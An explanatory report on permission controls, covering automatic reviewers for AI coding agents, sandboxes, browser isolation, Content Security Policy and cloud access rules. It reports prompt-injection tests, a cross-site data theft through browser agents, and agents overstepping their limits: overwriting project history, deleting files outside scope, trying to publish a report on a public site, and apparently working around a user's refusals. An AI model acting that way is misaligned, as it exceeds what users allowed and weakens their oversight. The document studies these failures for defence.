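The second stage removed about 95% of the false denials but let more overreach through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

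Later tests gave different rates. The 11% miss rate in the testers' experiment was measured on obvious dangers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

Anthropic commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several Claude models. None succeeded with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the reviewer had little left to stop. The test suggests a larger benefit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon after the test.

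OpenAI's Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without asking for approval, and its reviewer checks only those that need to go beyond the sandbox. The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's does, including tool output, and can look up missing facts. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that it blocked 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach.

### Testing reviewers on vague requests

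An independent test was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents 128 administrative tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests are deliberately vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The correct action is to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't specify this.

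The researchers recorded each action the agents proposed and whether the product's own reviewer approved it. They then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and which part of the system. The reviewers judged the same actions again with this sentence included.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
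|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, there was no clear evidence that any reviewer could tell the two kinds of action apart. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands. A careful colleague with the same information might also have approved them. The benchmark measures how reviewers handle missing instructions, so its miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where many requests are clearer.

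Stronger models did not solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more capable models judged both risk and intention better, but in Yang's test, using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses for Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. With that model, the reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

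Stating the limits also changed the agents' behavior. When the three agents started again with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the extra sentences from the correct answers, and a real user may not know all the limits or think to write them down.

### Whether an automatic reviewer is default-deny

An automatic reviewer is formally default-deny, because no action can run until the reviewer approves it, but the rules it uses to decide are default-allow. Anthropic's reviewer has more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and changing resources the agent did not create. It checks each action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. It normally allows an action that resembles nothing in the block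 rules.

This is close to the "enumerating badness" that Ranum criticised, though the rules describe kinds of harm instead of particular threats. A model can detect a deletion whether the agent uses rm or Python, so twenty rules cover far more than twenty entries in an antivirus catalogue. The rules still miss an action that is harmful only because of a fact nobody wrote down, such as who owns a file.

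Anthropic's instructions contain a stricter principle, that the reviewer should treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the reviewer applied this fully, it would block much ordinary work, because users ask for results and leave the agent to choose nearly every step. In practice, the principle matters mainly when an action already looks dangerous.

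Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang's runs with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. A default-deny rule would have refused all 30, but the reviewer approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Yang's extra sentence works as a small allowlist because it names what the agent may change and excludes everything else. The reviewers did far better with it than without it, but as with earlier allowlists, someone has to know enough to write it.

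### Ten thousand commands

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and five of them are dangerous. The table uses the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, the reviewer's detection rate of 89% from the same experiment, and the false-denial rate of 0.4% from March.

| | Person answering prompts | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 0.68 | 4.45 |
| Dangerous commands that run | 4.32 | 0.55 |
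| Harmless commands blocked | Not measured | 40 |
| Prompts a person must answer | 10,000 | Few |

The reviewer lets through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the person does. It also blocks about nine harmless commands for each dangerous one, but even a very accurate reviewer would do this when dangerous commands are so rare.

These rates come from different tests, so they are not a forecast. The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version of the reviewer, while the detection rates come from obvious dangers in a made-up project. If the reviewer missed 17%, as it did with real overreach in March, 0.85 dangerous commands would run. At the 54% miss rate from Yang's vague tasks, 2.7 would run. Nobody has tested people on either set, so those two figures can't be fairly compared with the 4.32.

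The calculation also assumes that the number of commands stays the same. With an automatic reviewer it can rise, because users don't have to answer prompts and can leave an agent running for hours. If the agent ran eight times as many commands, the number of dangerous ones would be back to roughly what it was before.

### Refusals that let the agent continue

When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. A false denial therefore often leads to just one extra attempt, so forty of them are less disruptive than they would be if each one stopped the work until a person returned. Claude Code asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask because the agent is running in an automated job, the harness ends the job.

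Codex has similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more try. This approval is much narrower than "don't ask again", and the reviewer can still refuse the action.

The weakness is that a refusal covers only one action, and the agent can often reach the same result by other means. Both companies instruct their agents not to work around a refusal, but whether another method is a safer alternative or a workaround depends on the reason for the refusal. Codex stopped asking and carried on after one of Salerno's interviewees turned down several of its requests. The interviewee thought Codex had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. Salerno and colleagues suggest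 that users need separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

An agent can show the same persistence after an ordinary failure. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### Fewer questions through sandboxing

Prompts and reviewers are both ways of deciding whether to approve an agent's actions. A sandbox reduces the number of these decisions, because commands that stay within its limits can run without approval. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it said that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

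OpenAI uses the two methods together, and the sandbox prevents most of the possible interruptions before the reviewer is involved. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

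A sandbox also enforces its limits regardless of how tired the user is or what the agent has read. But it allows both wanted and unwanted changes within those limits, so an agent can still delete the project it is working on. Sandboxes that were too strict, too loose or both contributed to 41 of the 290 reports in Zhong's collection. Repeated offers to run blocked commands outside the sandbox may also lead users to turn it off. OpenAI advises users whose routine work keeps triggering reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits, for example by adding one more folder the agent may write to. It also advises them to avoid broad rules for programs like Python.

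YoloFS holds back changes inside the limits until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. After each command, the agent saw a list of the files that had changed. It noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The user reviews the results once, at the end, which may suit people better than judging commands in advance. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without checking them. Undoing a change can't bring back a secret that has left the computer, so YoloFS still asks before a program reads a sensitive file.

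## Browser sandboxes: confining code without asking

Web browsers rely on sandboxes even more than coding agents do. A news page may run scripts from the publisher, its advertisers and several analytics companies, and people open dozens of such pages a day. Nobody could approve every script, so browser makers decided in advance on one set of limits for every page.

### The same-origin rule

The oldest of these limits, the same-origin policy, normally lets a script read only pages from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port. People stay logged in to many sites at once, so without this limit a script on a recipe page could copy their email from a webmail page open in another tab.

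The same-origin policy limits what a script can read much more than where it can send data. Pages routinely load images from other hosts, so a script can send data out by putting it in an image's address. A script from an advertiser's server also takes on the origin of the page that loads it, much as an advertising library in a phone app has all the app's permissions.

### What Chromium's broker permits

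In 2008 most browsers ran as a single program with all of the user's access. An attacker who found a flaw in the code that decodes images, for example, could take over the whole browser, then read the user's files or install malware. Barth, Jackson and Reis assumed in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that users would visit such an attacker's site, because setting one up and drawing visitors to it cost so little. A domain name and a server cost about $5, and in an earlier study, spending about $50 had brought a quarter of a million visitors to a site.

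Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, has two main parts. The rendering engine reads pages and runs their scripts, and the browser kernel manages the engine's access to the computer. Chromium starts each engine in a sandbox, where Windows refuses almost everything the engine tries to open, so the engine has to send its requests to the browser kernel.

| Request from the rendering engine | What the kernel does |
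|---|---|
| Display the page | Copies a finished picture into the browser window |
| Receive typing | Passes on only what the user types into the page |
| Upload a file | Allows only files the user has picked or dragged in |
| Save a download | Saves to one folder and refuses certain risky file names |
| Fetch a web address | Allows any address on the web |
| Open a file on the computer by its address | Refuses, unless the user opened a local file |

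Suppose someone attaches a CV to a job application. The kernel shows the file picker, the user chooses the CV, and the kernel records that this engine may upload that file. Choosing the file grants the permission, as with photo pickers on phones. Even if the job site has taken over the engine, it can't get the user's tax return.

The list is short because nearly everything a web page does can be done with a few operations. Google's engineers could write the list once for everyone, without knowing which sites people would visit.

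Web access stayed open because so many pages load content from other hosts. Tahoma, an earlier research browser, restricted each site's network access, but the site's operator had to publish a list of addresses and the user had to approve the site. Chromium required nothing from operators or users, and it passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in one year and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70%) would have been inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the kernel. Eight of those came from poor checks on requests that a browser has to make anyway, so a larger sandbox would not have helped. The 70% covers only known flaws, and attackers may favour flaws outside the sandbox.

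Before Chrome's first release, its developers found a flaw in the browser that let a page request addresses it should not have been able to read. The browser kernel blocked requests for files on the user's computer, even though its designers had not known about the flaw. It still fetched pages from other websites, because the rendering engine was allowed to request any web address.

### A separate process for each site

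The 2008 sandbox protected the computer from websites but did little to protect websites from each other. One engine could hold pages from several sites, and an attacker who controlled it could act as the user on any of them. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, which could let a script read other data in its own process without any flaw in the browser. It exploits the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether the program needs them.

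Google had already been working on a stronger separation, called site isolation, and turned it on for all sites in Chrome 67 for desktop, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation*. Each rendering process now handles pages from only one site. An advertisement in a frame from another site gets its own process, and the browser withholds other sites' cookies and most of their private data from that process.

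Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, measured the overhead by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows. The median number of rendering processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and median memory use rose from 610 to 685 megabytes. Across the range of users, memory use rose by 9–13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, but going back to an earlier page slowed down more, by 28% among the quickest loads. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code and gave users no new decisions to make.

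The engineers also had to avoid false denials. Sites often mislabel files, so a filter that relied on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses. Chrome's filter also checks the contents and blocks less than 1%, mostly with no visible effect. Google received about 20 reports of bugs in the new design, none serious enough to turn it off.

Compatibility also made the boundary looser than the same-origin rule. Chrome groups pages by site, which puts mail.example.com and shop.example.com together, because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets a page change its origin. By 2025 fewer than 0.5% of websites used that feature, according to the *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, HTTP Archive's yearly survey of the web. Shares of page loads and of websites aren't directly comparable, but the original reason for grouping by site seems to have mostly disappeared.

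### Plug-ins ran outside the sandbox

Plug-ins were programs that added features browsers lacked, such as video and games. Internet Explorer ran them through ActiveX, and many other browsers used NPAPI, a 1990s interface that let Java and Microsoft's Silverlight run inside a page. Plug-in makers had written their programs to use the whole computer. Flash, the most common, could use the webcam and write to the user's files. Chromium therefore ran plug-ins outside its sandbox with the user's full access, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could install malware.

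Browsers later began requiring a click before running a plug-in. The click kept plug-ins from starting on pages where the user didn't need them, but it did not limit what a plug-in could do once it ran. The user also had no way to tell whether a page was about to exploit a flaw.

In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI. The Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) called NPAPI a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. Phones did not support it, and browsers could by then do much of what plug-ins had been used for. Google knew how many people used each plug-in in a month. The table combines its figures from that announcement, the Chromium Blog (2012) and Schuh's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014).

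| Plug-in | 2012 | September 2013 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 26% | 15% | 11% |
| Java | 12% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Unity (games) | Not listed | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Earth | Not listed | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Google Talk | Not listed | 8.7% | 7% |

Google planned to block all these plug-ins by default from January 2014, except for a temporary allowlist of the most popular ones. The list excluded Java because Chrome already blocked it for security reasons. Users could still allow a blocked plug-in on a particular site, but in July 2014 Google made the block harder to click past. It planned to end the allowlist in January 2015 and turn NPAPI off in April. Companies that were not ready would be able to override the April change until September 2015. Google had first hoped to finish removing NPAPI support in 2014.

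The remaining users were few, but some had no alternative. In a discussion titled *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, one person objected that Mexico's tax office depended on Java and Silverlight. A taxpayer can't rewrite the office's website or use a different tax office, and usage figures don't distinguish a taxpayer from someone watching a film.

Flash lasted longer because Chrome's built-in version didn't use NPAPI. In 2016 Google proposed that Chrome prefer a site's standard web content and ask before running Flash on a site that needed it (Fortune, 2016). The share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in July 2017 (Google, *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*). By early 2018 it was under 8%, a Google director told a conference (Fudzilla, *Flash gets old and runs out of steam*, 2018). Even so, Google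 planned to keep Flash until the end of 2020, when Adobe would also stop supporting it (Chromium Blog, *So long, and thanks for all the Flash*, 2017).

Blocking was only one reason for Flash's decline. Sites that wanted visitors on phones had to replace Flash anyway, and the replacement also worked on desktop computers. Most sites adapted within about four years under these favourable conditions, and Google gave the rest nearly three more years.

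### Content Security Policy: an allowlist of hosts

The sandbox and site isolation don't protect a site from hostile code inside its own pages, as in cross-site scripting. If a shop displays customer reviews without first removing any code from them, an attacker can post a review that contains a script. A customer's browser runs the script with the shop's origin, so the script can read whatever the customer can see there.

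Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site tell the browser which scripts to accept. The site sends a short policy with each page, such as this one:

```
script-src 'self' cdn.example.org; object-src 'none'
```

The first part allows script files from the site's own host and from cdn.example.org, and the second blocks plug-ins. If the malicious review tries to load a script from the attacker's server, the browser blocks it. It also blocks a script written directly into the page, unless the policy contains the keyword "unsafe-inline".

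Content Security Policy (CSP) is the closest precedent for the domain allowlists around agents, because in both cases software outside the untrusted code enforces a list of allowed hosts. But CSP is default-deny only for the kinds of content a policy covers. The sample policy has no rule for images and no catch-all rule, so images may still come from anywhere. CSP places no restrictions on a site that sends no policy.

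*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined 26,011 different Content Security Policy (CSP) policies, found in a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses. Of these, 22,425 were active and tried to limit scripts. An automated check found that 94.68% of those policies would still let an attacker run a script after finding a way to insert content into the page. Of the hosts that used CSP, 99.34% got no protection from cross-site scripting, though a few shopping platforms that used the same policy on many hosts heavily influence that figure.

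Most of these policies (87.63%) switched off their main protection by including "unsafe-inline" without any safeguard, probably because many sites had scripts written throughout their pages and would have had to rewrite them. About 21% also accepted scripts from any host. Like the firewalls in Wool's study that let some machines connect anywhere, these sites had lists that no longer restricted much.

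The researchers could still defeat 51% of the 2,437 policies without such obvious holes, mainly because a permitted host served something an attacker could use. Some hosts returned a script that included text chosen by whoever requested it, so an attacker could put code in that text and have the permitted host deliver it. Others offered AngularJS, a popular programming library that carries out instructions it finds in the page. Neither was a security flaw until sites began to treat the host's name as proof that its scripts were safe, so the hosts had no reason to change.

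Of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, 14 had content of this kind, although for two of them the attack needed another permissive setting. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could defeat 94.8% of policies of that length. Very short lists were much safer. Even if the ten hosts most useful to attackers had removed the content, the others would still have been enough to defeat 66% of policies.

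Narrower entries didn't solve the problem either. CSP lets a site permit only one folder on a host, but the browser stops enforcing the folder restriction if another permitted host redirects the request. The standard's designers accepted this gap to avoid a privacy leak. Agents' proxies have a similar problem with shared hosts such as GitHub.

A list of permitted hosts can take a lot of work to maintain. In February 2015 Google added a policy with such a list to Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Staff had to make five major changes to the policy that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included at least one that an attacker could use.

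### Marking scripts instead of listing hosts

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google proposed that sites mark the scripts they trust instead of listing hosts. Each time the server sends a page, it creates a random value, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script the developers placed in the page. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker can't include the value in a review because the server hasn't created it yet when the attacker writes the review.

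Trusted scripts often load further scripts, which do not carry the mark. The researchers added a keyword, "strict-dynamic", that extends trust to scripts a trusted script loads in the usual way. A trusted script can then load code from any host, so a flaw in how it chooses the address would let an attacker load a malicious script. Developers still have to rewrite some older code. Google Maps Activities already marked its scripts, so it switched without rewriting any, and its policy had needed no further changes by the time the researchers published.

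Sites have been slow to adopt CSP. HTTP Archive's 2025 survey found it on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier, but many used it for purposes other than restricting scripts, such as requiring encrypted connections. Of the policies with a rule for scripts, 92% contained "unsafe-inline", which permits scripts written into the page, about 20% used nonces and about 10% used "strict-dynamic". Browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when the policy also has a nonce, so the 92% overstates how many policies permit inline scripts. Even if every policy with a nonce also contained "unsafe-inline", roughly 70% would still permit them.

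Report URI (2026), a company that sells monitoring for these policies, found "unsafe-inline" in 46.8% of 170,057 policies on the top million sites in June 2026. Its figure is probably lower partly because its total includes policies with no rule for scripts.

Sites that did the work of adopting Content Security Policy (CSP) may have benefited a lot. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026), cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments for reported flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, after Google adopted CSP widely. But that share also depends on what other flaws people reported, and Google had other defences against cross-site scripting.

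### Extensions and permissive headers

Browser extensions restore much of the access that the same-origin rule removes. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as filling in passwords. Its developer declares which sites it needs, and a single entry can cover every site. A password manager has a good reason to request access to every site, since its users have accounts on many of them, but the same permission lets a dishonest extension read its users' email. Chrome shows the request when the user installs the extension, much as early Android did with apps. Users can later limit an extension to particular sites, or to pages where they click on it.

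Extensions can also weaken a site's own protection. Weichselbaum and colleagues cite an earlier study of Chrome's extension store, which found that many extensions altered the CSP of the pages they ran on. The researchers proposed that an extension should have to request the website's permission first. Until Google phased out NPAPI, an extension could also include an NPAPI plug-in, which ran outside the sandbox.

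Websites also reopen access through headers, the instructions a server sends along with a page or file. One header controls which other sites may load a file, and HTTP Archive found that 80.5% of the mobile responses that used it allowed every site. A related header can restrict what a page loads from elsewhere, but 86.5% of its uses on mobile had the value "unsafe-none", which has the same effect as leaving the header out. Some of this is deliberate. For example, a company that supplies fonts to other websites has to let them load its files. Settings are becoming stricter, as the 80.5% figure was more than ten percentage points lower than a year before.

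Frames show the same tendency under default-deny. A site that embeds another page can add a "sandbox" setting to the frame, which blocks scripts and many other features unless the site lists exceptions. Among mobile frames with this setting, 98.5% allowed scripts and 97.8% let the content keep its own origin. Most embedded pages need these permissions to work, and the setting still blocks whatever the site has not listed. HTTP Archive notes that default-deny also makes it very difficult for browser designers to add new features to the setting, because it blocks anything it does not mention.

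### Chrome's prompt for the local network

Barth and colleagues had excluded attacks on computers behind a firewall from their design's scope. For years afterwards, a public website could make the browser send requests to the user's router or printer. The same-origin rule usually kept the site from reading the reply, but the request alone might change a setting on a badly protected router.

In June 2025 Chrome for Developers (2025) announced a permission prompt for these connections, meant to protect routers and other devices and to stop sites from identifying people by what was on their network. The prompt also covers connections to programs on the user's device, which Meta and Yandex had used to track people on Android phones. Google first offered the restriction as an option for testing, and ordinary users began to see the prompt that autumn.

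Some legitimate services needed these connections. Okta, whose software signs employees in to their work accounts, uses the browser to contact its program on the same computer. Okta's *Chrome device permissions* tells users to select "Allow". UFV's *SharePoint / OneDrive Prompt to Access Local Network*, a Canadian university's help page, gives the same instruction for Microsoft's file-sharing sites. People who follow such instructions reasonably rely on their employer's judgment, but they may also learn to click "Allow" when an unfamiliar site asks.

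Up to Chrome 144, the prompt asked to "look for and connect to any device on your local network", which was more than Okta needed, since it contacts only the user's own computer. In later versions, the prompt asks for access to other apps and services on the device. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference for web developers, explains that the single permission was split into two, one for the local network and one for the user's own device. Someone can now sign in through Okta without also giving its page access to their printer.

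### Limits on which sites Chrome's agent can use

An agent that operates a browser can undo the separation between sites. If it reads a recipe page and the user's webmail in one task, the text from both ends up in the same model. A prompt injection in the recipe could then lead the agent to copy an email into a form on another site. Site isolation would still keep the pages in separate processes, but the agent would carry the data from one site to another.

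The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated such a cross-site theft in the agent mode of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers found that the conditions for the attack also existed in Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini, provided that a prompt injection succeeded.

In December 2025, Google published *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. If the user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site belongs on the first list and the grocery shop on the second. The browser can keep content from all other origins away from the model, including advertisements in frames on a page the agent may read.

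The model that plans the task proposes new origins, and a separate check decides whether they are relevant. This check does not receive the content of web pages, so an injection in the recipe can't reach it directly. If the injection tells the agent to open the user's webmail, the check has to determine that webmail isn't needed to buy groceries. The same-origin rule needs no such judgment, because the browser can compare two addresses exactly. Chrome's agent uses a list written by software that interprets the user's request, and the list may be too broad or too narrow.

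Chrome adds some fixed rules for its agent. The agent can open a web address written by the model only if the address is a known public one, which makes it harder to hide private text in the address. The agent must also ask the user before it visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is designed to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

The lists still let data pass between the sites on them. An agent that needs both a user's email and a public forum for one task could post the email on the forum if the other checks failed. Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, and did not yet include the full design's separate list of sites that the agent could only read. Parker wrote that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected users' tasks, and that Google would adjust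 the limits to reduce unnecessary friction.

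## Cloud access rules: denied by default, then granted too widely

Chrome's agent gets new lists of sites for each task, whereas a company's cloud access rules usually stay in place until somebody removes them, which often never happens. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, refuses every request that its customers' rules do not allow. But those rules tend to allow far more than people and programs use, and an intruder who takes over a program also gets the permissions it doesn't use.

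### Identities, roles and policies

A company that rents servers, storage and databases from a cloud provider controls them by sending the provider requests, for example to start a server or read a file. The provider's identity and access management (IAM) system checks whether each request is allowed. Each request comes from an identity, which may be a person or a program, and specifies an action, such as reading, and a resource, such as a database table. A policy is a list of rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. An identity can have its own policies or take on a role, which is a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials.

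A rented data centre has no clear boundary between inside and outside. Many customers share the same infrastructure, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out that the providers' control interfaces are on the Internet by design, so a thief can use stolen credentials from anywhere. Most of the identities that request access are programs, such as a website that reads its database without a person involved. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted ten of these "workload identities" for each human one. A large company may also have hundreds of staff working in one account. If they all shared a master password, the company could not let an accountant see the bills without also letting them delete the servers.

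### How AWS decides

For a request within one account, the procedure that AWS (2025) describes comes down to five steps.

1. If any policy that applies to the request denies it, AWS refuses, whatever the other policies allow.
2. If the organisation has set limits for all its accounts, those limits must allow the request. Otherwise AWS refuses.
3. A policy on the identity or on the resource must allow the request. Otherwise AWS refuses.
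4. If the identity or its current session has an upper limit of its own, that limit must allow the request too. Otherwise AWS refuses.
5. AWS carries out the request.

There are exceptions. Some grants written on a resource skip step 4, and the account's root user (its master login) has full access by default.

The order of the rules doesn't matter, so an administrator can't repeat the firewall mistake of putting the payroll rule too low on the list. The limits in steps 2 and 4 never grant access. An identity's upper limit is called a permissions boundary, and according to AWS, the identity can do only what both this boundary and its own policy allow. If the policy allows only reading and the boundary allows only writing, the identity can do neither.

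The organisation can set limits through service control policies, which restrict what the identities in its accounts can do, and resource control policies, which restrict what anyone can do to its resources. When an organisation turns on resource control policies, AWS attaches one that allows everything, and nobody can detach it. The organisation can therefore restrict access through these policies only by listing what to deny, so one of the outer limits on a default-deny system is default-allow.

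### One request under three policies

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes an online task manager with five functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. All five share a policy that grants six permissions for Amazon's DynamoDB database, though each needs only one of them. The function that lists tasks, for example, only needs to scan the table.

Suppose an attacker takes over that function and asks AWS to delete a task. If no rule denies the request and the company has set no outer limits, the result depends on step 3.

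| The function's policy | List the tasks | Delete a task | Read another application's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the task table | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| All six permissions, on the task table | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `dynamodb:*` on every table | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrow policy has no rule for deletion, so AWS refuses the request. In the last row, the asterisk is a wildcard that stands for every DynamoDB action, including deletion, so AWS deletes the task. The company could still prevent this with a service control policy that denies deletion, because a denial overrides any wildcard.

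The task manager works equally well under all three policies, so its users have no reason to complain about the widest one.

### Why people write wildcards

Microsoft's report counts more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms. To write a narrow policy, a developer has to know which of them a program needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta say that no provider publishes a complete, authoritative list, and they had to combine six methods to build their own for AWS. Felt and colleagues had much the same problem with Android's documentation.

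It is easy to leave out a permission that a program needs. Reading a file from S3, Amazon's storage service, requires one permission, but requesting a particular version of the file requires another. A developer who leaves out the second may not find out until a customer opens an old version. The developer can avoid this problem simply by writing `s3:*`, which allows every S3 action.

AWS also supplies ready-made policies for common jobs, much as the makers of coding agents supply preset lists of hosts. These policies are often broader than one application needs, and the customer doesn't control them. In December 2021 AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support service. It had meant to let the service see only information about the files.

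Another shortcut is to write one policy for a whole application. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 applications and found that 699 had a single policy, while 52 relied on separate policies for their functions.

### How much access goes unused

The usual measure of excess access is

unused share = 1 − (permissions used ÷ permissions granted).

A role that has 50 permissions and uses five has an unused share of 90%.

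Yeboah-Duako and Datta used source code to estimate how many granted permissions go unused. Their tool searched each application for calls to AWS, worked out which permissions those calls needed, and compared them with the application's policies. The policies granted 538,390 permissions in total and the code needed 1,896, leaving 99.65% unused.

Wildcards account for nearly all of this. The 184 applications that used them to grant permissions averaged 2,878 permissions each and held about 98% of all permissions granted, while the other 605 averaged 15. The medians, nine permissions granted and one needed, better describe a typical application.

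The tool found excess permissions in 48% of the applications. The true share is probably higher, because the tool reported no excess in about two-fifths of the applications with wildcards, and few programs are likely to need every action a wildcard allows. But the tool misses calls made through some outside libraries, so it can report a necessary permission as excess. The applications were public GitHub projects built with one popular framework, and companies may write stricter policies for systems that hold customer data.

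Some of the unneeded permissions would be useful to an attacker. The policies for 93 applications included permissions that could help someone gain higher privileges, but only 19 applications needed them. The policies for twelve applications included permissions that could be used to interfere with security monitoring, for example by turning off logs, and none of the twelve needed them.

Companies that sell tools for managing permissions report similarly high figures, but they count different things. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications rather than cloud infrastructure. Workers left 96% of the permissions unused over 90 days. Much of this comes from people who never used the application at all. In most applications, only about four workers in 100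 took any action. Among workers who used at least one permission, the unused share was 83%.

Sonrai, which sells a service for locking unused permissions, found that 92% of identities with sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days, but it gives no sample size. The title *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* is misleading because an identity could leave its sensitive permissions unused and still use many others. Microsoft (2021), which also sold permission management software, reported that over 90% of identities across more than 150 organisations used less than 5% of their permissions.

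All these sources suggest that cloud access is granted too widely, but an unused permission isn't always a mistake. A company may go years without restoring a backup and still need permission to do it. The unused share also counts every permission equally, whether it lets someone read the name of a server or delete a database. A company could therefore lower its unused share by removing thousands of harmless permissions without becoming any safer.

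### When "access denied" gives no reason

Some excess access dates from a system's initial setup. Administrators grant more later, when a legitimate user can't get in and they have to fix it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined such cases in forum and mailing-list discussions. In 38.1% of them, the fix granted too much access and created a security weakness. People who ask strangers for help probably have harder problems than usual, so the share may be lower for everyday requests.

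Many of these mistakes came from trial and error. Administrators rely on the system's log to find out what went wrong. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that 87.0% of the administrators in Xu's study checked the log and only 1.6% looked at the source code. The log often doesn't help, because five widely used server programs logged nothing by default at between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where they could refuse access.

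Shen and colleagues describe a user who could not download a video from a file server. The log recorded only "Permission Denied". The administrator opened the file to everyone, changed its owner, and removed a setting that limited who could log in. None of this worked, because a separate rule on the server blocked files whose names matched a pattern. An administrator who tries several such changes may not reverse them all once the user has access.

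Even an administrator who understands the problem may choose the broad fix because it is easier. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, gives the example of a volunteer who needs to read one year's applications to a university. The administrator can write a new rule for that year's folder or add her to the staff group, which can read every year's applications. Either change gives her the files and ends her complaints. On one forum, the most popular answer to an Apache web server problem was to turn off access control altogether.

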